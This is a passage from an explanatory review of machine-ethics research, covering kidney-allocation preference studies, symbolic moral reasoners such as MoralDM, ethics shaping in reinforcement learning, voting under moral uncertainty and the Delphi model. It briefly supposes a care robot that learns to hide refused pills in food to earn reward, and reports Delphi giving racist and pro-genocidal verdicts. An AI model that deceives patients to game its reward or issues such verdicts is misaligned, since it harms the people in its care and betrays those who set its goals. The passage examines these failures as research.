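All these surveys assume that a person would give the same answer on another day. The Moral Machine could hardly test this, because it had about 26 million possible dilemmas and a user almost never saw the same one twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested it by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of two studies recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions to be included.

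Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times that a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 appearances of a pair would score about 59% on average. Stability was above 99% on the three easy pairs and averaged between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

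One controversial pair shows why. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. (They also differed in weight and expected working hours.) To measure how close such a choice was for each participant, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard preference model for pairwise comparisons:

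log(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is A's value on a feature minus B's, and each *w* is the weight the person gives to that feature. Suppose a hypothetical person gives weights of 0.1 to a year of life, 0.8 to a dependent and 0.2 to a year of waiting, and ignores everything else. The sum is −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the model predicts that he chooses A about 55% of the time. If he gave a dependent a weight of 2, the sum would be 1.4 and the prediction would rise to about 80%.

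People were less stable when the model put the two patients close together (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The instability is a problem for anyone fitting a preference model, because the close cases that provide the most information about where people draw the line are also the ones they answer least reliably.

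Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people on 73.4%. The gap is surprisingly small, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while those of the same person used one session each and so had much less data. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without exception, models of different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. This is a fairer benchmark for the 79.6%, and the difference still suggests that people changed how they decided between sessions.

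Some of this change may come from people rethinking their views. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of kidney decisions, found that some participants came to consider fewer factors over time. Models trained on the answers of participants whose judgments were unstable made more errors as time passed. A builder should update the model if a person has changed his mind, but it would be better to average his answers if he was tired or distracted. Builders need to ask people more than once to tell which happened.

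### How people reason about kidneys

A model may predict a person's choices without reproducing their reasoning. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, including two pairs for which Boerstler and colleagues had found people's answers to be unstable.

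The common linear model scores each patient by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Some participants scored patients roughly this way, but half of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. A linear model cannot represent this because it counts the second child exactly as much as the first. Two others thought that dependents mattered only if they or the patient were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another. Another participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close.

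While explaining themselves, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted information that the descriptions left out.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that current models fail to capture much of how people decide. Their examples support this for a plain linear model, but some of the failures are easy to fix. For example, an engineer can replace the number of dependents with a variable for whether someone has any. It is harder to fix the model for each person, because people need different fixes and a list of pairwise choices may not reveal which. Interviews are also limited, because people can invent tidy reasons after choosing, and many participants confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would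 recommend. The recommendation may be more useful for setting hospital policy, but a preference model doesn't learn it from their choices.

### Deciding by lot

If people are evenly divided, or think that neither person has a better claim, the machine could choose at random. Yu and colleagues mention suggestions that self-driving cars should "let fate decide", and link them to a 1984 article by the philosopher John Broome. Choosing at random is attractive because it gives each person a chance without anyone having to rank their lives. Ignoring personal features doesn't guarantee this, because a car that always stays on course ignores age and gender but gives the person in its path no chance.

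Choosing at random leads to more deaths on average when the groups differ in size. Suppose a car must kill either one person or five. Always saving the five means one death, while a fair coin means three on average. A lottery that gives each group a chance in proportion to its size saves the five with probability 5/6, for an average of about 1.7 deaths. Since most people in these surveys wanted to save the larger number, they would probably reject the coin here. The case for a coin is stronger when the numbers are equal and the groups differ only in age or gender.

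Drawing lots is also different from copying the spread of public opinion. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares people with AI models on kidney choices. It criticises the models for answering deterministically where human judgments vary, and discusses fine-tuning them to represent a wider range of morally plausible choices. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a machine that reproduced their answers would spare the young 74% of the time, while one that followed the majority would always spare them. Only a fair coin would give the 480 who wanted equal treatment what they asked for, and it would overrule the 500 who wanted to favour the young.

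A lottery for kidneys could be limited to close calls. Boerstler and colleagues observe that patients care who is chosen even if the decision-maker is indifferent between them. An open lottery would give each patient a known chance of getting the kidney, which would no longer depend on the day the decision-maker was asked.

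## Programming one agent with rules, values and past cases

Surveys and panels of ethicists cover only the cases someone thought to ask about. An agent that meets a new case needs a procedure for reaching a verdict from a description of the situation. Five designs published between 2008 and 2018 rely mainly on rules, values and past cases that people supply. They differ most in how they treat an act that would do good but breaks a rule.

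### MoralDM: rules and past cases side by side

People often refuse to sacrifice some lives to save more. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) takes an example from a psychological study. A convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy. Psychologists explain this by protected values, such as the belief that causing a death is wrong. People who hold such a value focus more on the act than on how many lives it would save, so they prefer to do nothing.

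MoralDM reproduces this pattern. It takes a scenario in simplified English, a culture's protected values, and a library of solved dilemmas. A language program, with some human help, translates the scenario into logical statements about who can do what and which deaths would follow. MoralDM then adds up the lives for each choice. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900.

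Next, the program checks whether the two totals are close. They count as close if the difference between them is at most *k* times the larger one, where *k* is between 0 and 1. Totals of 100 and 60, for example, are close if *k* is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3. A protected value raises *k*, which makes the program less sensitive to numbers. Three rules then apply:

- If no protected value is at stake, choose the highest total.
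- If one is at stake and the totals are close, choose the option that doesn't violate it.
- If one is at stake and the totals are far apart, choose the highest total.

Under the last rule, saving enough lives outweighs a protected value in MoralDM, although people who hold such values say they would not trade them for any benefit.

In the famine case, MoralDM treats the totals as close and leaves the convoy alone. The published formula doesn't give this result, because the difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, twice the size of either total, and no permitted *k* would make them close. The program presumably calculates something slightly different from the formula.

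A second module works by analogy, in parallel with the rules. It scores how well the causal structure of the new dilemma matches that of each solved one. A solved case counts if its score passes a threshold and its totals were close together or far apart, as in the new dilemma. The module picks the option that the most cases support. One match for the famine dilemma is about road safety, where moving funds to another area would save 200 lives but lose 50. The program had left the funds where they were, so by analogy it does not redirect the convoy. If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. If only one of them produces an answer, it uses that answer, and if neither does, it gives no verdict.

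Dehghani and colleagues ran three tests, counting an answer as correct if it matched what participants in the original studies had chosen. In the first, MoralDM was correct on all eight dilemmas, although the analogies alone failed on three. In the second, it was correct on 11 of 12. The rules answered only eight of these, partly because the program lacked the information that land could be a protected value for Israelis in a dilemma about settlements. Analogies supplied the answer in three of the other four, for instance through a comparison with a dilemma about a nature reserve. The third test gave the analogy module every possible library of one to seven of the eight original dilemmas, 254 libraries in all, and tested it on the rest. With more cases, it gave more correct answers and failed to answer less often. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically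 significant.

The first two results are less impressive than they look. In all eight dilemmas of the first test, people had preferred the option with the lower total. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, later set aside most of their dilemmas because the right answer was always "do nothing", so a system could score well by chance. A program that always chose to do nothing might have done about as well as MoralDM. The tests also measure agreement with people, who may be wrong.

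### Cheaper analogies

The original MoralDM compares each new dilemma with every solved one, which becomes too slow as the library of solved cases grows. It can also pick a misleading match. In an example from Blass and Forbus, a bomb threatens nine guests in a restaurant. Most people accept throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, but not throwing a guest onto the bomb, although the numbers are the same and the stories share most of their details. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of preventing a greater harm but forbids causing them as the means.

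Blass and Forbus's version first uses rules to establish protected values and a few other facts, and then decides by analogy. The program quickly compares the contents of cases to select up to three similar ones, and runs the slow structural matching only on those. It also merges similar solved cases into generalisations. A fact that appears in one of four merged cases gets a probability of 1/4, and facts with probabilities below a cutoff are left out of the matching. As more cases are merged, it therefore matters less whether the danger was a bomb or a trolley, while the relation between the death and the rescue remains. The program rejects any analogy that implies something it has already recorded as false.

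They tested this on eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs. People accept the action in one dilemma of each pair and reject it in the other, so always doing nothing would get only half right. Searching the generalisations was exactly as accurate as comparing every case, and both methods got each of the eight dilemmas right when they had the other seven to learn from. The number of analogies the program had to check did not increase as the library grew. The 2008 method had reached at most 75%, but the comparison is rough because the two papers describe their eight dilemmas differently.

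The program's rules had already worked out whether a death was a means of preventing the harm, and each solved case came with a statement of the facts that justified the answer, so the program only had to learn which of a handful of prepared facts to match. The check for false implications also meant that, in this test, the program either answered correctly or gave no answer. It could answer wrongly if it lacked the fact that exposes a bad analogy. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary.

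### Judging with beliefs, desires and ranked principles

MoralDM has one fixed way of settling conflicts between rules and outcomes. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the designer choose the principles and rank them. They build on a common design for software agents, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the actions it has chosen). Their procedure has four steps:

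1. *Awareness* turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
2. *Evaluation* lists the actions that are possible and the actions that would satisfy a desire.
3. *Goodness* uses moral values and rules to label actions as moral or immoral in the situation.
4. *Rightness* tests each action against several ethical principles, each of which returns yes or no, and selects the action that does best on the highest-ranked ones.

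Judging goodness separately from rightness allows an action to be bad by the rules but still right overall. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple.

The pill robot's dilemma shows how this works. In an invented version, the robot believes that its patient is competent, has refused his heart drug and is in serious danger without it. It wants him to get the drug, so explaining the risk, calling the doctor and hiding the pill in his food are all desirable, while accepting his refusal is not. Its designer has written five moral rules:

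- Protecting a patient from serious danger is good.
- Respecting a competent patient's refusal is good.
- Leaving a patient in serious danger is bad.
- Going behind a competent patient's back is bad.
- Deceiving a patient is bad.

The designer also ranks three principles. Under the first, an action is acceptable if the agent desires it and no rule condemns it. This resembles an example in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, 2016). Under the second, an action is acceptable as long as no rule condemns it. Under the third, the agent must desire the action and at least one rule must support it.

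| Action | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept the refusal | No | No | No |
| Call the doctor | No | No | Yes |
| Hide the pill in his food | No | No | Yes |

The robot therefore explains the risk. Suppose the patient still refuses, and the designer has allowed only one explanation. Calling the doctor and hiding the pill now tie, even though hiding the pill breaks two rules and calling the doctor breaks only one, because the number of violations doesn't matter under these principles. The designer could break the tie by adding a principle against deceit. If the drug were a painkiller, the rules about serious danger would not apply. Accepting the refusal would then be the only remaining action that broke no rule, so the robot would accept it.

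Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness. It can't represent a patient who is slightly confused or a dose that is fairly important unless someone sets a threshold and writes a rule for each side of it.

The same procedure lets an agent judge others, with three levels of knowledge about them. In a *blind* judgment, the agent applies its own beliefs, rules and principles to what the other agent did. In a *partially informed* judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's, such as its beliefs about the situation or its moral rules. In a *fully informed* judgment, it replaces all of them. In the demonstration program, Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person, and sees Little John give money to Peter. He finds this unethical when judging blindly, but ethical when he uses Little John's beliefs that Peter is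 poor and Paul is rich. A care robot could similarly misjudge a nurse who withholds a pill because she knows the patient has already had one.

Cointe and colleagues later applied the procedure to software agents that trade financial assets. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use it to form an image of each other's ethical behaviour, and they base their cooperation on that image. When the order among rules is explicit, engineers can also check whether an agent follows it, and *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* shows how they could prove that it does.

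### Separating causes from values

In the robot example, the designer decided that calling the doctor counts as going behind the patient's back. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to programs that take many such answers from the programmer, for instance by stating outright that a certain action is an intentional killing. They want the program to work out more of the answer itself. Their framework is a logic program with four parts:

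- The *action model* takes the initial facts and an action, and simulates what happens over time.
- The *causal model* traces which events are consequences of the action.
- The *model of the Good* scores events. It multiplies the number of people affected by the weight of their group and the importance of the right or value involved.
- The *model of the Right* applies an ethical principle and labels each action permissible or impermissible.

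The first two parts contain no ethics, so an engineer can change what counts as good without changing the simulation. Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments. One of them, Gamma, cures 50 patients, but 30 of those survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Treatment (100 patients each) | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Score if helpfulness is good | Score if respecting the right to life is good |
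|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | +60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | +5 | +50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 | +40 |

The scores in the last column follow from the rule that an event is good if it involves people and doesn't violate their right. Patients on whom the treatment has no effect therefore count in its favour as much as those it cures. This reverses the order of the treatments and changes several verdicts.

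| Principle | Permitted if helpfulness is good | Permitted if respecting the right to life is good |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits must not be smaller than costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Choose the best total (act utilitarianism) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Follow rules with good overall results (rule utilitarianism) | All three | All three |
| Avoid the worst single consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Doctrine of double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
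| Code of conduct that forbids killing | None | None |
| Kant's rule against using people merely as means | None | None |

The framework makes these disagreements easy to trace. Double effect rules out Gamma in both columns because deaths lead to cures in the causal model. Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha, even though Alpha kills more people than it cures, because the programmers put all three treatments under a single rule about "uncertain cures" and the total for that rule is positive.

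The program's version of Kant's rule is doubtful, because it forbids any action that affects someone in a way that was not the action's aim. This would forbid most medicine, since drugs have side effects. Kant objected to *using* people, which a side effect usually doesn't involve. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of many possible translations and that the program handles intention only implicitly. In the example, the programmer writes in the doctor's aims.

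The program also does not settle what the doctor should do. It reports what each principle permits but does not rank the principles, and under two of them it forbids every treatment. The simulation did not include the obvious alternative of giving no treatment. Berreby and colleagues designed the framework to assess actions and left open how an agent should use the assessments.

### Game trees with forbidden acts

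Game theory gives AI researchers a general language for decisions, so an improvement in one application often helps in others. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) looked for an equally general framework for moral decisions, so that builders would not need many ad hoc rules.

Conitzer and colleagues started from the game tree. Each fork is a player's choice or a chance event, and each end point has a payoff for every player. A program solves the tree by working backwards from the end points and choosing the branch with the highest expected payoff at each fork. Because the payoffs come at the end, an ordinary tree cannot mark an act as wrong in itself. One of their slides shows a simple card game in which a player receives a king or a jack and then raises or checks. Raising with the jack is a bluff, which is fair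 play in cards, but the same tree and payoffs could describe a seller who hides a fault in a car.

A designer could subtract a penalty from every end point that follows a lie, but a large enough profit would outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty would rule out any action with the slightest chance of leading to a lie. According to Yu and colleagues, Conitzer and colleagues instead proposed extending the tree with passive actions that an agent can choose in order to stay ethical.

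Suppose that getting the drug into the patient is worth 10 (the numbers here are invented). Hiding the pill works 90% of the time, so its expected payoff is 9. If the robot accepts the refusal, there is a 20% chance that the patient changes his mind, so the expected payoff is 2. A program that only maximizes expected payoff would hide the pill. If hiding is marked as wrong and accepting is available as the passive action, the robot accepts. It would still accept if the drug were worth 10,000, whereas MoralDM overrides a protected value when the difference between the totals is large enough. Which behaviour is better depends on whether any benefit should override a protected value, and people who hold such values disagree with utilitarians about this.

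The tree also doesn't determine which acts to mark as wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a system could learn this from human judgments, with the game-theoretic analysis as one input.

### Measuring the distance from an ethical ordering

Forbidding an act outright leaves no room for small departures from an ideal. Loreggia and colleagues (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, measure how far an agent's own preferences are from an ethical ordering and let the agent follow its preferences if they are close enough. They represent the preferences and the ordering as conditional preference networks (CP-nets). A CP-net has a table for each variable that ranks that variable's values given the values of any others it depends on.

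Suppose a robot follows a care home manager's preferences about when and where to hand out pills. Let *a* mean on time and *a′* late, and let *b* mean in the lounge and *b′* in the patient's room.

| Question | Manager's preference | Ethical preference |
|---|---|---|
| On time or late? | On time | On time |
| Where, if on time? | Lounge, because it is quicker | Room, for privacy |
| Where, if late? | Room, where nobody notices the delay | Lounge, where staff can watch for ill effects |

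If being on time matters more than the place, these tables give two complete rankings:

- Manager: *ab* > *ab′* > *a′b′* > *a′b*
- Ethics: *ab′* > *ab* > *a′b* > *a′b′*

Four outcomes make six pairs, and the two rankings order two of them differently: *ab* and *ab′*, and *a′b* and *a′b′*. The distance is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. If the designer sets the limit at 0.4, the robot may follow the manager's ranking. If the limit is 0.25, the robot has to move towards the ethical ordering. Adopting the ethical preference for on-time pills would be enough, since only one pair would still differ and the distance would fall to 1/6.

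This kind of measure is called the Kendall tau distance. As *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (2022) explains, Loreggia and colleagues generalised it to partial orders, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, so the fast approximations that Loreggia and colleagues provide are useful. The researchers also found in experiments that conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of the agent's decisions, as judged by its own preferences. This is encouraging, but the experiments didn't test whether the ethical ordering itself is any good.

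A weakness of counting pairs is that it treats every pair as equally important. Suppose one manager disagrees with the ethical ordering only about on-time pills and another only about late ones. Both managers' orderings are at a distance of 1/6 from the ethical one, so both pass a limit of 0.25. But a robot that is always on time would hand out pills in the lounge every day under the first manager's ordering and never under the second's. A designer who cares about privacy would need to weight the pairs or check the top choice separately.

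More recent work uses preference models to represent when people accept exceptions to a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, studied judgments about cutting in line. Their graphical model of preferences, which draws on psychological theories that distinguish fast from slow moral thinking, predicted these judgments better than standard machine learning methods. Such a model could help a designer decide which exceptions people would tolerate, instead of setting one limit for all of them.

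### What the designs can explain, and how they fail

If a relative asks why the robot did something, each design can produce a different kind of record.

| Design | What the relative could see | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | The protected value, or the past case that matched | A missing rule or a misleading analogy |
| Cointe and colleagues' judgment process | The moral rules involved and the principle that decided | Ties, because there are no degrees |
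| Berreby and colleagues' framework | The chain of causes and each principle's verdict | Principles that conflict without a priority |
| Game tree with forbidden acts | The options the robot had and the act it ruled out | No basis in the tree for choosing which acts to rule out |
| CP-net distance | The pairs of outcomes on which preferences and ethics differ | Trivial and serious disagreements count the same |

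Some of these failures are easy to detect. MoralDM returns nothing when it has neither a rule nor an analogy, and a program can check for a tie, so in both cases the robot could call a person. A misleading analogy or a poor translation of Kant is more dangerous because the resulting verdict looks normal. In MoralDM's second test, the rules failed to resolve four dilemmas but gave no wrong answers, while the third test showed that analogies could be wrong quite often. This supports following the rules when rules and analogies disagree, at least for dilemmas like these.

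Designers can fix a missing rule by adding one, but someone needs permission to change the rules. Yu and colleagues recommend a review mechanism to prevent abuse if people can update a system's norms. Without review, a manager in the care home could delete the rule against deceiving patients because it slows down the morning round.

### Adding a language model

All five designs need someone to turn an ordinary situation into symbols. In 2008, software could not yet understand unrestricted English, so Dehghani and colleagues had to encode eight of the twelve dilemmas in their second test by hand. Language models can now draft such descriptions from ordinary prose. They could also suggest missing facts, such as that land can be a protected value. This makes it practical to have a language model describe the case and a logic program apply the ranked principles and record which principle decided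 the case.

The verdict then depends heavily on the description. In the robot example, suppose the language model describes calling the doctor as "seeking medical advice" instead of "going behind the patient's back". The call then breaks no rule, so it satisfies all three principles and ties with explaining the risk. The robot might call the doctor at the first refusal, even though the logic program applied its rules correctly. Keeping the description in the record would let a person find the mistake afterwards. To catch it beforehand, an engineer could generate several descriptions of the same case and pass the case to a human if they lead to different verdicts.

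The two parts can also work in the opposite order, with the language model proposing an action and the logic program checking it before the robot acts. A proposal to hide the pill would break the rule against deceit. But the model might propose "mixing the medicine with food to make it easier to swallow", which is acceptable if the patient has agreed to it. To distinguish this from hiding the pill, the logic program needs a fact recording the patient's refusal and a rule linking that refusal to what is in his food.

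## Training one agent from examples and rewards

A designer can write a rule against a trick, such as hiding a refused pill in the patient's food, only if they foresee it. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its behaviour from rewards instead of having it spelled out by a designer. It tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many trials it builds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual pattern of choices, called its *policy*. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. The agent mostly picks actions with high estimates.

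The agent learns only what the reward measures. If the pill robot earned 10 points whenever its patient swallowed a pill and nothing else affected its score, it would start hiding pills in food once it discovered that this worked.

### Rewards taken from how people behave

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Wu and Lin take the missing part of the reward from records of ordinary human behaviour. The people in the records need not be doing the agent's task. A shopping robot could learn to help a lost child from records of people strolling around a shopping district, provided that most of them behaved ethically.

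In each state, the method compares the agent's probability of choosing an action with people's probability of choosing it. It then adds an amount H to the task reward:

- H = −cₙ × D if the agent is more likely than people to choose the action, and people's probability is below a low threshold τₙ.
- H = +cₚ × D if the agent is less likely than people to choose it, and people's probability is above a high threshold τₚ.
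- H = 0 otherwise.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices in that state differ from people's. It is the sum, over all actions, of the agent's probability of choosing the action times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to people's. The designer sets the constants cₙ and cₚ.

Suppose action A earns 10 and action B earns 8, while 5% of people choose A and 95% choose B. An agent that knows only the task rewards picks A about 88% of the time under the rule Wu and Lin use to turn estimates into probabilities (with the temperature set to 1). D is then about 2.3. If cₙ is 1.3, the penalty on A is about 3, which lowers its value to about 7 and makes B the better choice.

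But the penalty shrinks from 3 as the agent's choices approach people's. Once the agent picks A half the time, the penalty is only about 1.1, too little to cancel A's lead of 2. The designer needs a larger cₙ, or a bonus on B to make up the difference.

If the percentages were reversed and A were harmful, the same formula would reward harm. In a care home where 95% of recorded carers hid refused pills in food, the robot would get a bonus for hiding them and a penalty for asking the patient again. A much smaller majority would have nearly the same effect. Wu and Lin convert records into probabilities with a formula whose confidence setting they put at 0.95. If three of four recorded people did one thing and the fourth did another, that formula gives the majority's action a probability of 99.7%. If there are no records for a state, every action gets the same probability, so no threshold is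 crossed and the robot gets only its task reward.

Wu and Lin tested the method in three small simulations. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk, earning 20 for reaching it and losing 1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The babies don't affect the task reward, but the simulated people usually walk around the quiet ones and comfort the crying ones. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned to reach the milk about as fast. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it could plan a route past several of them.

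In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight, and injured cats lie in some of the lanes. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit without a significant change in collisions or total reward. In *Driving and Rescuing*, the car picks up elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. With ethics shaping, it rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower task reward.

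The last result is the most informative because the agent had to give something up to be helpful. The grid has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot could often be considerate without taking a longer route. In all three tests, though, Wu and Lin generated the "human" data themselves, using programs that followed the ethical rule they wanted the agent to learn. The tests show that the method can transfer a rule from data to an agent, but not that records of real people's behavior contain the rule.

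### Why the added reward must not cancel out

Engineers normally add rewards to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot small bonuses as it gets closer to its goal. The standard safe method is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and moving from state *s* to state *s′* earns an extra γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount on later rewards. This provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is no use for ethics shaping.

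To see why, suppose that in the grid a quiet baby's square has a potential of −5, every other square has 0, and there is no discounting. The robot loses 5 when it steps onto the baby and gets 5 back when it steps off. Over a whole route, these extra rewards add up to the potential of the last square minus that of the first, whichever way the robot went, so trampling the baby along the way adds no penalty overall. Likewise, if A and B both start from the same state and end the task, they get the same extra amount and A stays 2 points ahead. Ethics shaping has to change which policy is best, so its penalties must not cancel out in this way.

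Rewards that don't cancel can keep an agent from finishing its task. A robot that gets a fixed bonus for each baby it comforts might walk back and forth collecting bonuses and never fetch the milk. Wu and Lin's bonus limits this risk because it stops once the agent is as likely as people to choose the action.

### Acting while unsure which theory is right

Ethics shaping copies people, so the designer doesn't have to choose an ethical theory. A designer who would rather write a theory into the reward has to decide which one, and philosophers don't agree. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest giving each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and letting all of them influence the agent. The designer might set the credences from personal belief or from a survey. Unlike methods that average models of people's preferences, this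 one combines ethical theories.

The obvious method multiplies each theory's scores by its credence and adds them up, but this works only if the theories use a common scale. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases, a trolley problem, the agent can do nothing and let the trolley hit a crowd, switch it onto a track with two people, or push a large man in front of it. The table uses their scores for a crowd of ten. The scaled columns give each score's distance from that theory's average, in standard deviations.

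| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, scaled | Deontological, scaled | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | +0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | +0.98 | −0.21 |

With the raw scores and equal credences, switching wins. Multiplying every deontological score by 100 leaves the deontologist's preferences unchanged, but doing nothing then wins, even if the credence in deontology is only 10%. Neither theory provides a basis for choosing between the two sets of scores. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of its scale, and they tried two voting systems.

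In *Nash voting*, every theory gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions during an episode. The system weights the votes by credence, and the theories learn to vote strategically against each other. In the three-option problem, the theory with the higher credence always got its favourite option, so the agent pushed the man or did nothing and almost never took the compromise. In a simpler, single-decision problem, the size of the crowd made no difference because each theory used its whole budget however much was at stake. The agent responded better to crowd size when it faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how large the second crowd would be, because saving votes could then be useful.

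*Variance voting* removes strategic voting. It divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread, as in the scaled columns, then weights them by credence and adds them up. Switching wins in the table, and multiplying the deontological scores by 100 no longer changes the result. The full method averages the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when the stakes under that theory are higher than usual.

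The drawback is that adding an option both theories rank last can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can only switch the trolley onto one person (−1 for both theories) or let it hit ten (−10 for the utilitarian, 0 for the deontologist). It switches if it has 60% credence in utilitarianism and the spread is taken from this situation alone. Now suppose it can also press a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. This widens the utilitarian spread so much that the gap between −1 and −10 counts for almost nothing, and the agent lets the ten people die.

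A designer could delete the button in this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to generalise that repair. There may be none, because by Arrow's impossibility theorem a deterministic voting system can't always respect unanimous preferences and also ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result. The theorem doesn't rule out their other suggestion, which is to ask people how bad a broken duty is compared with a death and build a common scale from the answers. For the pill robot this may be more practical than a vote, since a care home needs only a handful of such comparisons.

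### Delphi: learning verdicts from labelled examples

Delphi learned from labelled examples rather than from rewards or theories. It takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a verdict, such as "it's bad". The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released it in October 2021 with a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

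Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned on common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments compiled from four existing datasets. They describe the people who made these judgments as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Some of the examples are used to train the model on how context changes a verdict. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing it to save a child okay, and killing it to please a child wrong.

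Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of the examples held back from training. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 79.5%. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on questions from the same collection, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put examples in its prompt. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on just 0.1% of the data, so the underlying model had probably learned most of what the test covers before this training.

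The public soon found worse failures than the test had. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the team admitted that Delphi struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

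Jiang and colleagues measured the bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. The rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers wrote that people *should* have the right, so some denials may have described the world as it is. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

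The team tried two fixes. Delphi+ had extra training on corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, which cut the denials from 1.3% to 0.7%. A hybrid version breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, and adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill". It then keeps the judgments that fit together best. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid rated it negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on provocative questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

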